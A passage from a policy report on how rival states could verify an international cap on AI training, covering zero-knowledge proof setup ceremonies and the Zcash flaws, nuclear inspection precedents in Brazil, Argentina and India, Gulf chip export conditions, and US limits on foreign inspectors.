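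With Dual EC in mind, Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, worked out which protections can survive if an enemy chooses the parameters:

| With honest parameters | With an enemy's parameters | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| No false proofs, full secrecy | No false proofs | No |
| No false proofs, full secrecy | Full secrecy | Yes, on a strong assumption |
| No false proofs, limited secrecy | No false proofs, limited secrecy | Yes |
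| No false proofs, full secrecy | Limited secrecy | Yes, on a weaker assumption |

Limited secrecy means that if several records would have satisfied the proof, nobody can tell which one the host used. This may protect very little in an AI agreement, because the host has committed to one particular model.

The first combination is impossible because cryptographers define full secrecy to mean that someone who made the parameters could produce an equally convincing proof without knowing the host's secret. That person could also produce convincing proofs of false statements.

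The host can therefore keep its secrets safe no matter who makes the parameters, but the inspecting state can't be equally sure of avoiding false proofs. So two states could simply have the inspecting state make the parameters alone. It has no reason to help the host deceive it, and the host's secrets are safe if the host uses a suitable system and checks that the parameters have the right form. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state would make the parameters for checking the other.

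Letting the verifying country generate the parameters works less well when several countries need to check the proof. India could not rely on a proof made with American parameters unless it trusted the United States not to lose the secret or share it with the host. The host could make a separate proof for each country, but even one proof about an AI model takes a lot of computing. If the countries generated the parameters together in a ceremony, they could all check the same proof.

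The host's specialists would still have to study the proof system itself. PLONK, a popular proof system, was already used in several applications when Sefranek's *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* found and fixed a weakness in how it kept data secret. Its designers had argued only informally that its proofs revealed nothing about that data.

### Ceremonies so far

Wang and colleagues list about 40 ceremonies. Most were for cryptocurrencies and related projects, and none was between governments. They vary enormously in size:

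| Ceremony | Contributions | Data per participant | Time per contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash, 2016 | 6 | 7 GB | About 2 days |
| Powers of Tau, 2017–18 | 87 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau, since 2019 | 80 when surveyed | 97 GB | 24 hours |
| Ethereum, 2023 | 141,416 | 7 MB | 3 minutes |

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who is paying whom. A false proof could create money from nothing, so Zcash's developers took precautions when generating the proof system's parameters. They bought new computers, removed the wireless and network chips, carried data between machines on DVDs and destroyed the computers afterwards, according to Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019). The six participants included Edward Snowden and a Bitcoin developer who had criticised the procedure.

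Zcash's developers had to fix the list of participants in advance, which encouraged rumours of a conspiracy. Powers of Tau let people join while it was under way. One pair of participants generated their random numbers from the radioactive decay of Chernobyl graphite (CoinDesk, *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste*, 2018). Filippo Valsorda, who later checked the origin of the NSA's curves, wrote a separate version of the software that several other participants used.

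The largest ceremony was for Ethereum, a blockchain network, and ran for 208 days. It received 141,416 contributions from a smaller number of people, since many came from people who controlled several linked accounts, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2024). The extra contributions can't weaken the result, but a suspicious government would gain little from thousands of contributions by strangers. Bellare and colleagues asked who would run such a ceremony and why anyone should trust them, given that companies had cooperated with the NSA. A state can avoid that question by making its own contribution.

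Existing parameters are too small for some proofs about AI. Perpetual Powers of Tau covers statements of up to about 270 million equations. A single proof that hashes the 32-billion-weight model from the last section would need about 250 billion, even with the efficient Poseidon function. If the work of generating parameters grew in proportion to the number of equations, each participant would have to handle about 90 terabytes and spend two and a half years on its contribution. The host could instead split the claim into about a thousand smaller proofs.

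### A flaw in the published scheme

On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, noticed a mistake in the mathematics behind the 2016 ceremony, according to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019). The academic paper describing the proof system had included some unnecessary parameters, and the participants had generated and published them.

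*On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) explains that these extra parameters let anyone turn a valid proof of one statement into a proof of another. The verifier checked that two parts of the proof matched, but a cheat could use the extra parameters to change both parts so that they still matched. If an AI agreement had relied on this system, a host could have turned a proof about a harmless model into one about a dangerous model without knowing any participant's secret.

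Only four people knew about the flaw until the company fixed it in October 2018, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Zcash disclosed it the following February. Before the disclosure, the company had quietly withdrawn the public record of the ceremony because it contained the dangerous parameters. The company found no evidence that anyone had created false coins.

Secrecy was probably the right decision for a currency whose users would have lost money if the news had leaked. But if one party to a treaty had kept a similar secret, the other would have wanted to know who could have forged proofs during those months.

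No one has publicly shown that a dishonest participant compromised any of these ceremonies. This is only weak evidence that all of them were sound, since proofs forged with a stolen secret would look genuine.

### Would rivals avoid the setup altogether?

Several proof systems need no secret. The table compares typical proof sizes for a computation of about a million steps:

| System | Secret setup? | Size of proof | What it relies on |
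|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Yes, partly specific to each kind of statement | About 0.2 KB | Special elliptic curves |
| PLONK | Yes, one for all statements up to a size limit | 0.5 KB | Special elliptic curves |
| Bulletproofs | No | About 1.7 KB | Ordinary elliptic curves |
| Supersonic | No | 10 KB | Number systems whose size nobody can calculate |
| Hash-based systems | No | Tens to hundreds of KB | A hash function |

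Blockchain projects prefer very small proofs because thousands of computers have to store and check each one. Proof size would hardly matter under a treaty. Even at 200 KB each, weekly proofs would total only about 10 MB a year.

Speed matters more, because checking a Bulletproof takes time in proportion to the computation it covers, which rules it out for large AI models. Wang and colleagues argue that systems with a separate setup for each kind of statement offer the fastest proving and checking and the smallest proofs. If such a system greatly reduced the computing a host had to do, the host might prefer to hold a ceremony.

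But the public parameters always contain τ in disguised form. A quantum computer, or a mathematical advance against elliptic curves, could recover it long after every participant had destroyed its share. Whoever did so first could then forge proofs without anyone noticing. The companies that announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 did not say whether elliptic curves were affected, which makes this risk harder to dismiss. A hash-based system avoids it. (Bellare and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't rule out such systems, because their security arguments treat the hash function as perfectly random, an assumption the result does not make.)

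Rivals would therefore probably choose a hash-based system if it was fast enough. They would have fewer secrets to worry about, but a flaw in the software could still lead them to accept false proofs. In May 2022 Zcash launched Orchard, a new part of its network that used a proof system without a trusted setup. On 29 May 2026 the security researcher Taylor Hornby found that Orchard had been open to counterfeiting since its launch. The software did not restrict one of the values in a calculation, so a cheat could insert false numbers and still pass the check.

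Hornby found the flaw with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before, and built a working attack in a test environment. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that developers fixed the flaw within days, but that cryptography alone can't show whether anyone had used it before then. They thought it unlikely that anyone had, partly because leading cryptographers had missed the flaw for years.

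An inspecting state could not safely assume the same about a rival with expert codebreakers and its own AI models. Whichever system it chose, the inspecting state would want to search the software for such flaws before relying on any proof, and to keep searching as AI models improved.

### What would a ceremony between states need?

Each state should write its own software from a shared specification, because one hidden weakness in a common program could leak every participant's secrets. Participants in Ethereum's ceremony could choose among about ten independent versions. Wang and colleagues found that many smaller projects published too little documentation for outsiders to write their own software.

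A state would also want to use its own computers, preferably ones that had never been connected to a network. Almost any computer could handle a ceremony the size of Ethereum's, so China could use a processor of its own design. The secret should come from a source of randomness that the state controls, because a rival could predict a secret produced by a generator like Dual EC even if the state followed every rule.

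Deleting the secret is difficult. Bottinelli points out that software can leave copies of it in a computer's memory, and that programming tools sometimes remove the instruction to erase them. Destroying the machine is safer, and cheap by the standards of arms control.

Every party should keep a complete copy of the transcript (the public record of each contribution and its proof), so that no state could later remove a contribution without the others noticing. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) recommends that either every participant or every user check the final parameters, instead of relying on the coordinator to do it. In the original method, checking one contribution to parameters for about two million multiplications could take 55 minutes. At that rate, checking twenty contributions would take less than a day, and the paper describes a much faster check.

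The states would have to decide who coordinates the ceremony. Every ceremony that Wang and colleagues studied relied on a central coordinator, who could have refused a contribution. Rival governments might prefer to exchange files directly and publish each step in several places.

A participant could also stall the ceremony by not taking its turn. Ben-Sasson and colleagues note that the others could easily identify which participant was responsible. A cryptocurrency project can carry on without that participant, but a state that missed its turn would have no reason to trust the result.

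Letting states add contributions later would ease this problem. With some systems, a state can update the existing parameters at any time, and one secure update is enough to protect them from then on. The *Perpetual Powers of Tau* ceremony, for example, has accepted contributions since 2019. A state that joined the agreement years later, or one that suspected spies had stolen its first secret, could add a new secret without asking the original parties to start again.

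This favours systems like PLONK, whose parameters work for any statement up to a certain size. With Groth16, the states would have to repeat part of the setup after each update and whenever they changed the rule to be proved, and they would probably change the rules for AI.

An update protects only later proofs. The new member would still have to trust the original parties for anything proved under the old parameters, so it might ask the host to prove the most important claims again.

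## What would nonaligned states accept?

Most nonaligned states can't respond to doubts about American chips by making their own, as China can. They import nearly all their AI chips, so suppliers can attach conditions to the sale. Few of these states train the largest models, so a cap of 10²⁶ operations would restrict them little today, but it might keep them permanently behind. Many also resent the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an AI cap could seem similarly unequal if it took effect after American and Chinese companies had trained their largest models.

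Many of these states would need very little checking. It would take about 8,000 of the chips in the earlier example, running for a full year, to reach the cap. A country with far fewer could just report its imports, and the IAEA has similar light rules for countries with little nuclear material. India and the Gulf states would need more checking. The Indian government's shared pool alone had about 38,000 AI chips of various types by early 2026.

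### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In February and March 2004, IAEA inspectors visited a uranium enrichment plant that Brazil was building at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Panels hid the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Brazil had to accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it argued that inspectors didn't need to see the machines to tell whether anyone was diverting uranium, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

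Brazilian officials said the centrifuges were 25 per cent more efficient than others and that competitors would like to copy them. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports a more practical worry that two hours' warning of a visit would be too short to cover the sensitive parts. Others suspected that the design wasn't Brazil's own. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* points to a German centrifuge expert, wanted in Germany for selling blueprints to Iraq, who had apparently helped Brazil too. Brazil would have had reason to hide either an efficient design or a foreign one even if it had no intention of building a bomb.

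Brazil and the IAEA compromised in late 2004. The exact terms are confidential, but Brazil reportedly made the panels smaller. Inspectors could see pipes and valves, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts. The IAEA also increased its surveillance of the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the centrifuges.

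This works because inspectors can measure what enters and leaves the centrifuges without knowing how the machines work. If 1,000 kilograms of uranium go in and 990 come out, they know that 10 are missing. They still need to see the pipes, because a hidden connection could bypass the scales. The power sensors described earlier apply the same idea to a data centre, though much less precisely.

Brazil has not signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, sometimes at short notice. In October 2004 its foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said Brazil would delay signing to avoid revealing its technological advances, according to EBC's *Amorim* (2004). In May 2026 its delegation told a review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that such protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and can't be a condition for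 using rights under the treaty (Delegation of Brazil's *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026)).

Secrecy may have been the main obstacle in 2004, but the complaint about inequality has lasted longer. In a document for the 2015 review conference (United Nations, 2015), Brazil argued that any new verification duties must be weighed against the nuclear powers' duty to disarm. Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil joined the treaty assuming it would never have to accept more inspection than it already had. Better ways of hiding centrifuge parts would not remove that objection. An AI agreement that started with light checks and tightened them later would probably meet the same resistance, unless the original text set out the later steps.

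### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil has been more relaxed about inspectors from Argentina, its old rival. Military governments in both countries pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and each was suspicious of the other's progress. Civilian governments took over in the 1980s, and in 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In 2022 it was still the world's only two-country nuclear inspectorate. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes how it works.

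Argentine and Brazilian experts inspect sites in each other's countries. Most have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, so they know the equipment well. A laboratory in one country may analyse samples from the other. The two governments equally split the budget of about $5 million a year.

Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's nuclear inspectors several years before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had stayed out of because they considered it discriminatory. A participant recalled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that the first plan, in 1990, was for each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other's sites. The two governments created a joint agency instead, and in December 1991 they signed an agreement that also brought in the IAEA. Without the IAEA, other governments could have suspected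 the neighbours of covering for each other.

Argentina and Brazil follow the same nuclear inspection rules, but Brazil bears a heavier burden. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), inspections and design checks that year took 156 inspector-days in Argentina and 387 in Brazil, although Argentina had slightly more visits. Brazil's total is probably higher because ABACC pays special attention to its enrichment plants. Brazil still praises the system, and the Soviet Union accepted a similar imbalance under the INF Treaty.

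Other rivals would find ABACC hard to copy. Two of its directors told Dunlap that engineers from Argentina and Brazil had learned to trust each other before the politicians did, and had already made their nuclear accounting systems compatible. Neither country had nuclear weapons to hide, whereas India and Pakistan both have them and have gone only as far as exchanging lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992. A regional inspectorate for AI would therefore be more plausible in South America than in South Asia.

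### India chooses its own sites

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so most suppliers refused to sell it nuclear fuel and technology. In 2005 the United States offered to reopen this trade if India separated its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones.

India offered inspectors access to 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building, which would raise the share of capacity under inspection from 19 to 65 per cent by 2014. The plan, set out in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), left out the two fast breeder reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium, and any civilian facility inside a larger site of military importance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*,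 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had announced the 65 per cent figure to parliament a few days earlier, and Washington accepted it.

Under the final terms, set out in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), India alone decides which sites to offer for inspection, and it has to declare them only once it judges that conditions are right. The preamble says that India's consent depends on a reliable supply of foreign fuel and on support for a fuel reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors. If the supply fails, India may take "corrective measures", which the agreement does not define.

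India's civilian and military nuclear programs are not fully separate. *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* describes a category of civilian sites that nobody inspects, and argues that even some inspected sites may add to India's stock of uninspected material usable in weapons.

Such gaps would make an AI cap ineffective. If India had 100,000 of the example chips and opened 65 per cent of them to inspection, the other 35,000 could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 83 days. Large exclusions were workable under the nuclear deal because it did not limit India's weapons, and inspectors only had to keep civilian material out of the weapons programme. A cap covers all of a country's computing, so the excluded sites would have to be small or be checked in some other way.

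The supply guarantee would carry over more easily. India might ask for a stock of spare chips, assured firmware updates, and the right to stop sending logs if a supplier cut India off.

### What the Gulf states accepted for chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have agreed to conditions that Brazil would probably call discriminatory. In November 2025 Washington authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as the example chip, so either purchase would be enough to reach the cap in about six weeks. The companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the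 department's export bureau would monitor compliance. The department did not spell out the requirements. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, a January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, raised the idea of publishing them.

Georgia Adamson, a researcher who had visited one of the Emirates' AI data centres, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that many of them barred Chinese nationals from entering. She said American cloud companies were to operate about 80 per cent of the computing capacity shipped to the country.

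In February 2026 G42 announced plans for a much more thorough system that would verify the location of its American chips, monitor them continuously and use cryptography to track their work down to individual tokens. G42 described this as an intention rather than a finished product. An American official said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

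The United States relaxed its terms for the Emirates in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), government agencies there, G42, its affiliate Core42 and a list of American companies no longer need licences for advanced AI chips, but everyone else still does. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again, though the rule doesn't define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. The law firm expects the rule to become the template for other Gulf states.

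In return, the Emirates got chips, and the same rule made it easier for them to buy American military equipment and satellites (Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Emirati ambassador presented the November approval as a partnership between the two countries and mentioned Emirati investments in American data centres (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

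These deals show that some governments will let a foreign power monitor their AI chips if the reward is large enough. They are weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a treaty, because the known terms are meant to keep chips away from China and do not limit what anyone trains. The deals could even obstruct a treaty. If an American company trained a model in Abu Dhabi, China would want to check that it had stayed under the treaty's cap, but Chinese inspectors could not enter a site that bars Chinese nationals. Both sides might accept inspectors from a third country.

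The Gulf's willingness may not last. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that tracking requirements like those in the Chip Security Act will drive buyers towards suppliers they see as more neutral. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly over fears of American control through its software. So far Gulf buyers have stayed with Nvidia, but they have had no equally good alternative. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes how heavily they depend on Nvidia. If China had good chips to spare, Gulf buyers could demand easier terms from both suppliers.

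### Sovereignty and access in AI diplomacy

In UN talks on AI, developing countries have said much more about access to AI than about verification. The Group of 77, which speaks for more than 130 of them, has mostly asked for training, technology transfer and a larger say in the rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Both deal only with civilian AI and have no inspection powers. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

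India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi that month. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made national sovereignty one of his five principles for AI, by which he mainly meant a country's right to its own data. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, argued for a central UN role and warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few countries and companies. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that called for wider access to AI. The declaration was voluntary and set no limits, so there was nothing to verify. At the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains that includes the United Arab Emirates.

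Brazil and India differ more on military AI. Brazil supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas India voted against a UN resolution on the subject in 2023. India would probably want to keep its military computing out of any AI agreement, as it kept its military reactors out of the nuclear agreement.

India is much more willing to inspect other countries' technology. Since June 2021 its telecoms operators have had to buy new network equipment from sources the government trusts. Since April 2025 makers of internet-connected security cameras have had to submit their hardware, software and source code for testing in approved laboratories before they can sell new models. The main fear was Chinese spying, but the rule applies to every manufacturer. After foreign companies objected, India dropped an earlier plan to make telecoms suppliers deposit their source code.

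A government with these habits would be unlikely to install an American or Chinese monitoring device on trust. It would want to test the device and its firmware in its own laboratories, or take part in the kind of joint manufacture described earlier.

### Would a UN or regional inspectorate help?

Brazil's diplomats like to describe regional inspection as "neighbors watching neighbors", a phrase they used in Delegation of Brazil's *XRNPT*. Many governments would presumably also prefer a UN body to inspectors from Washington or Beijing. But in practice, who does the inspecting has mattered less than what the host got in return and whether it considered the rules fair:

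| Arrangement | Who checks | Equal rules? | What the host gets | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Experts from the two countries | Yes | The same access to its neighbour | Yes |
| Basic safeguards in Brazil | IAEA, with ABACC | Not for nuclear powers | Its rights under the treaty | Yes, with some parts covered |
| Additional Protocol in Brazil | IAEA | Not for nuclear powers | Little | No |
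| Safeguards in India | IAEA | India picks the sites, as nuclear powers do | Fuel and nuclear trade | Yes |
| Chip conditions in the Emirates | US government | No | AI chips, easier arms purchases | Yes |

Brazil's most public quarrel over inspections was with the IAEA, not with a rival state, so calling the inspectors a UN body would not have settled it. The Emirates accepted monitoring by a single foreign government because the chips were worth it. A UN inspectorate would still have one clear advantage in that it could apply the same rules in Virginia and Shenzhen as in São Paulo. If it inspected only the smaller countries, it would probably seem as unfair as the nuclear system does to Brazil.

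Nonaligned states would want different things in return for accepting verification. India and the Gulf states have treated inspection as something to exchange for technology, so an assured supply of chips might persuade them. Brazil told the 2026 review conference that access to peaceful nuclear technology is a right that political conditions must not restrict, so it might take offence at an offer of chips for inspections and care more about whether the United States and China were under the same checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that verification could help to share AI's benefits as well as prevent an arms race. Countries that can't build the largest models would find this more appealing if the agreement also gave them affordable use of such models.

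Hosts may also want protection for the sites they declare. In its May 2026 statement, Brazil condemned attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection and warned that such attacks could gravely weaken the logic of verification. A government that gave inspectors the coordinates of its largest data centres could reasonably ask the other parties to promise not to attack those sites.

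## Would the United States accept the same measures on its own soil?

An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would almost certainly be reciprocal, so Chinese inspectors could do in Virginia whatever American inspectors could do in Shenzhen. The United States has faced the prospect of foreign inspections before, at missile sites, chemical plants, nuclear sites and biological laboratories. It rejected the biological agreement, and in the other three cases it limited what inspectors could do on American soil.

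### Anywhere, at any time

In March 1987, during the INF Treaty negotiations, the Reagan administration proposed letting inspectors visit any site that might hold banned missiles. One version would have given the host country two hours' warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. Some American hardliners hoped the demand would make Moscow reject the treaty, Time reported. The Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting the demand and offering to go further, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that published the declassified records.

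The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the American proposal because they feared Moscow might agree. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet visitors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Privately owned plants posed another difficulty. Senator Dale Bumpers said Congress would have to pass a new law to let Soviet inspectors into them, but Pentagon officials doubted that one was needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*.

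In late August the United States cut its demand back to a few sites. The White House said the stricter checks were unnecessary because the two sides now planned to eliminate these missiles completely. This was partly true, since a complete ban is easier to check than a limit. But an official history, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), also cites reciprocity. American officials weighed the benefits of such inspections against Soviet access to sensitive sites and private property, and chose the narrower demand.

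The file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a December 1987 speech by Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers. Nitze said that only inspections anywhere and at any time could offer hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors that right in America was not in the country's interests. He thought a few hidden missiles would matter little, because the Soviets could not test them or train troops to use them without the Americans noticing.

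That reassurance would not apply to AI, because a state could secretly train a model and test it in the same building. Nitze also said that the START treaty would need inspections of suspect sites because it would limit weapons instead of banning them. A cap on training would also be a limit, so Washington would probably have to let Chinese inspectors visit some suspect sites in America, though it could restrict how often they came and what they saw.

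### Chemical samples and nuclear sites

In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. Title 22 of the U.S. Code prohibits sending inspection samples to a laboratory outside the country. Inspectors also can't examine research, pricing or patent data unless the convention requires it. If a site's owner refuses entry, the government needs a warrant, and for a challenge inspection it must show a judge probable cause.

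Congress wanted to protect military secrets and companies' confidential information, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Supporters replied that a presidential veto violated one of the convention's basic premises and that other countries might copy it. The ban on exporting samples also has a drawback. Inspectors carry their own instruments and would rarely need an outside laboratory, but when they did, its analysis might settle whether a country had cheated, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology.

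The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry all accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's checks, but members of Congress objected. An AI agreement could run into the same trouble even if the Pentagon and the AI companies supported it, because a treaty needs the Senate's consent and Congress would probably have to pass a law to carry it out.

A recording of a data centre's network traffic is the closest equivalent to a chemical sample. If Congress applied its rule on chemical samples to these recordings, Chinese inspectors would have to analyse them in America. China's data laws would probably keep American inspectors from taking their recordings home, so both governments might accept a system in which recordings are analysed in the host country and only the results leave.

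The United States has also accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the agreement on wider inspections that Brazil refuses to sign. As a recognised nuclear power it had no duty to do so, and its participation is "completely voluntary" under American law (U.S. Code's *22 USC 8101*). The American version is nearly identical to the one for states without nuclear weapons, except that it exempts activities "of direct national security significance", according to the American nuclear regulator (NRC's *Additional Protocol*).

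A 2006 law makes that exemption very broad. The government may not declare to the IAEA any defence or energy department site that has direct national security significance, and the agency may not inspect such a site. American officials must accompany inspectors at all times. The agency may take environmental samples only if the president finds that the samples will help it detect secret nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code, setting a good example for other countries is not a sufficient reason.

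The exemption does little harm to nuclear inspections, because the treaty does not limit American weapons. The same exemption in an AI agreement could make the cap meaningless, since an exempt site with a hundred thousand of the example chips could reach the limit within a month. Each side could safely exempt a small site, but its armed forces would probably ask for a much larger one.

### The biological weapons protocol

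The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspectors. In July 2001, after six and a half years of talks on a protocol to add some, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said his government could not support the draft even with changes.

USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see only a small, fairly random sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme, so it had the most secrets at risk. Companies could lose secrets too, because even a plant's capacity or layout might help a competitor. If companies covered up too much, a hostile government could accuse them of hiding something. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections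 physically possible would not produce accurate and complete information.

In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, the British critics Pearson, Dando and Sims called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. China called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable", according to the Acronym Institute. Cuba complained that American negotiators had demanded weaker clauses and then rejected the text partly because it was weak. The complaint was partly justified, though other governments were also holding out and the talks might have failed anyway.

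Mahley was describing the worst case in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which no level of monitoring is both strict enough to work and safe enough to accept. Whether AI fits that case depends on the rule being verified. Mahley contrasted biology with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants. Training the largest models is more like making those ingredients, since it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A rule about what smaller models may do would be closer to biology, because people can run them in far more places.

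### Chinese equipment beside American chips

American policy on Chinese equipment has become much stricter in 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment and companies, including Huawei, that it considers a security risk. In June it moved to ban imports of everything these companies make, including older models it had approved, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). In July the FCC (2026) banned new devices that contain the companies' components. The order applies to what the FCC calls "logic-bearing" hardware.

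The FCC's Covered List used to consist mainly of particular suppliers but now covers whole categories of foreign technology (Badgi, 2026, *The FCC Covered List*). The additions include foreign-made routers, drones and power inverters (Lerman Senter, *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*).

The FCC has also been drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, the parts that send data through fibre-optic cables in data centres. China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026) reported in August that the FCC could still change or drop the plan, and that officials feared Chinese companies could use the parts to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Chinese officials expressed similar fears about Nvidia's H20 chip.

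A network tap would sit on the same cables as these transceivers, so Washington would be very unlikely to accept one made in China. A current sensor clamped around a power cable would be less alarming, because it can't read data directly. But its recorder contains logic, and the July order would probably bar the recorder if a listed company had made the parts. Congress could exempt treaty equipment, and would find this easier if American engineers had helped design the sensor, or if an American factory made it and Chinese specialists took apart a random sample.

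### Who may see inside an American AI company?

American companies mainly fear that someone will steal their models' weights. A large model can fit into about a terabyte, so an inspector who got a copy could carry it out on a memory card. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test those guidelines in a government facility. It also recommends helping companies defend against rivals who train their own models on an American model's answers. The government will be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors until it is confident that it can prevent theft.

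AI companies have begun to give some outsiders more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. All four can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

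The companies chose these evaluators, none of which works for a rival government. Wagman (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that evaluators inside companies solve a problem within the laboratory, not one between rival states. Beijing would have little reason to rely on a report by Americans invited by an American company. Still, the arrangements may give the companies useful practice in separating what an outsider needs to know from what the companies must protect.

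The United States has admitted rivals' inspectors to more dangerous places than a data centre. Soviet inspectors monitored the gate of a missile plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules, and Russians counted warheads at American bases until 2020. Both tasks were narrow, and the inspectors could not copy a weapon by looking at it. The United States might accept Chinese inspectors on similar terms, for example to count chips at a declared civilian site with American escorts. It would be much less likely to let them read code or question researchers. At present, though, many data centres with American chips don't admit Chinese nationals, even in the Emirates.

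### The American debate

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. They worried that AI would soon automate AI research. IFP notes that their letter did not justify its claims in detail, and warns that slowing AI down should not be taken lightly. But IFP thinks the risks are serious enough to prepare for.

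IFP wants a federal AI testing body to lead a consortium with industry that would develop verification equipment and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, while tightening controls on chips and chipmaking machines, partly to gain more leverage. China reacted angrily when Dario Amodei combined the same two ideas in September, so the proposals might win support more easily in Washington than in Beijing.

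Some of the engineering has started. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a trial in which the company is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo, which builds such equipment and so has a commercial interest in it, argues that states can check a few narrow claims while the host withholds its weights and data. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes.

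Much of the case against verification is the same as Mahley's in 2001. Inspectors might learn more than the agreement required, and as long as American models are ahead, equal access would give China the more valuable secrets. Michael Kratsios's warning that dialogue must not drift towards global governance suggests that some in the White House would be hard to persuade. Tests like Lucid's could show how much a particular device leaks but could not rule out a trick that nobody had thought of.

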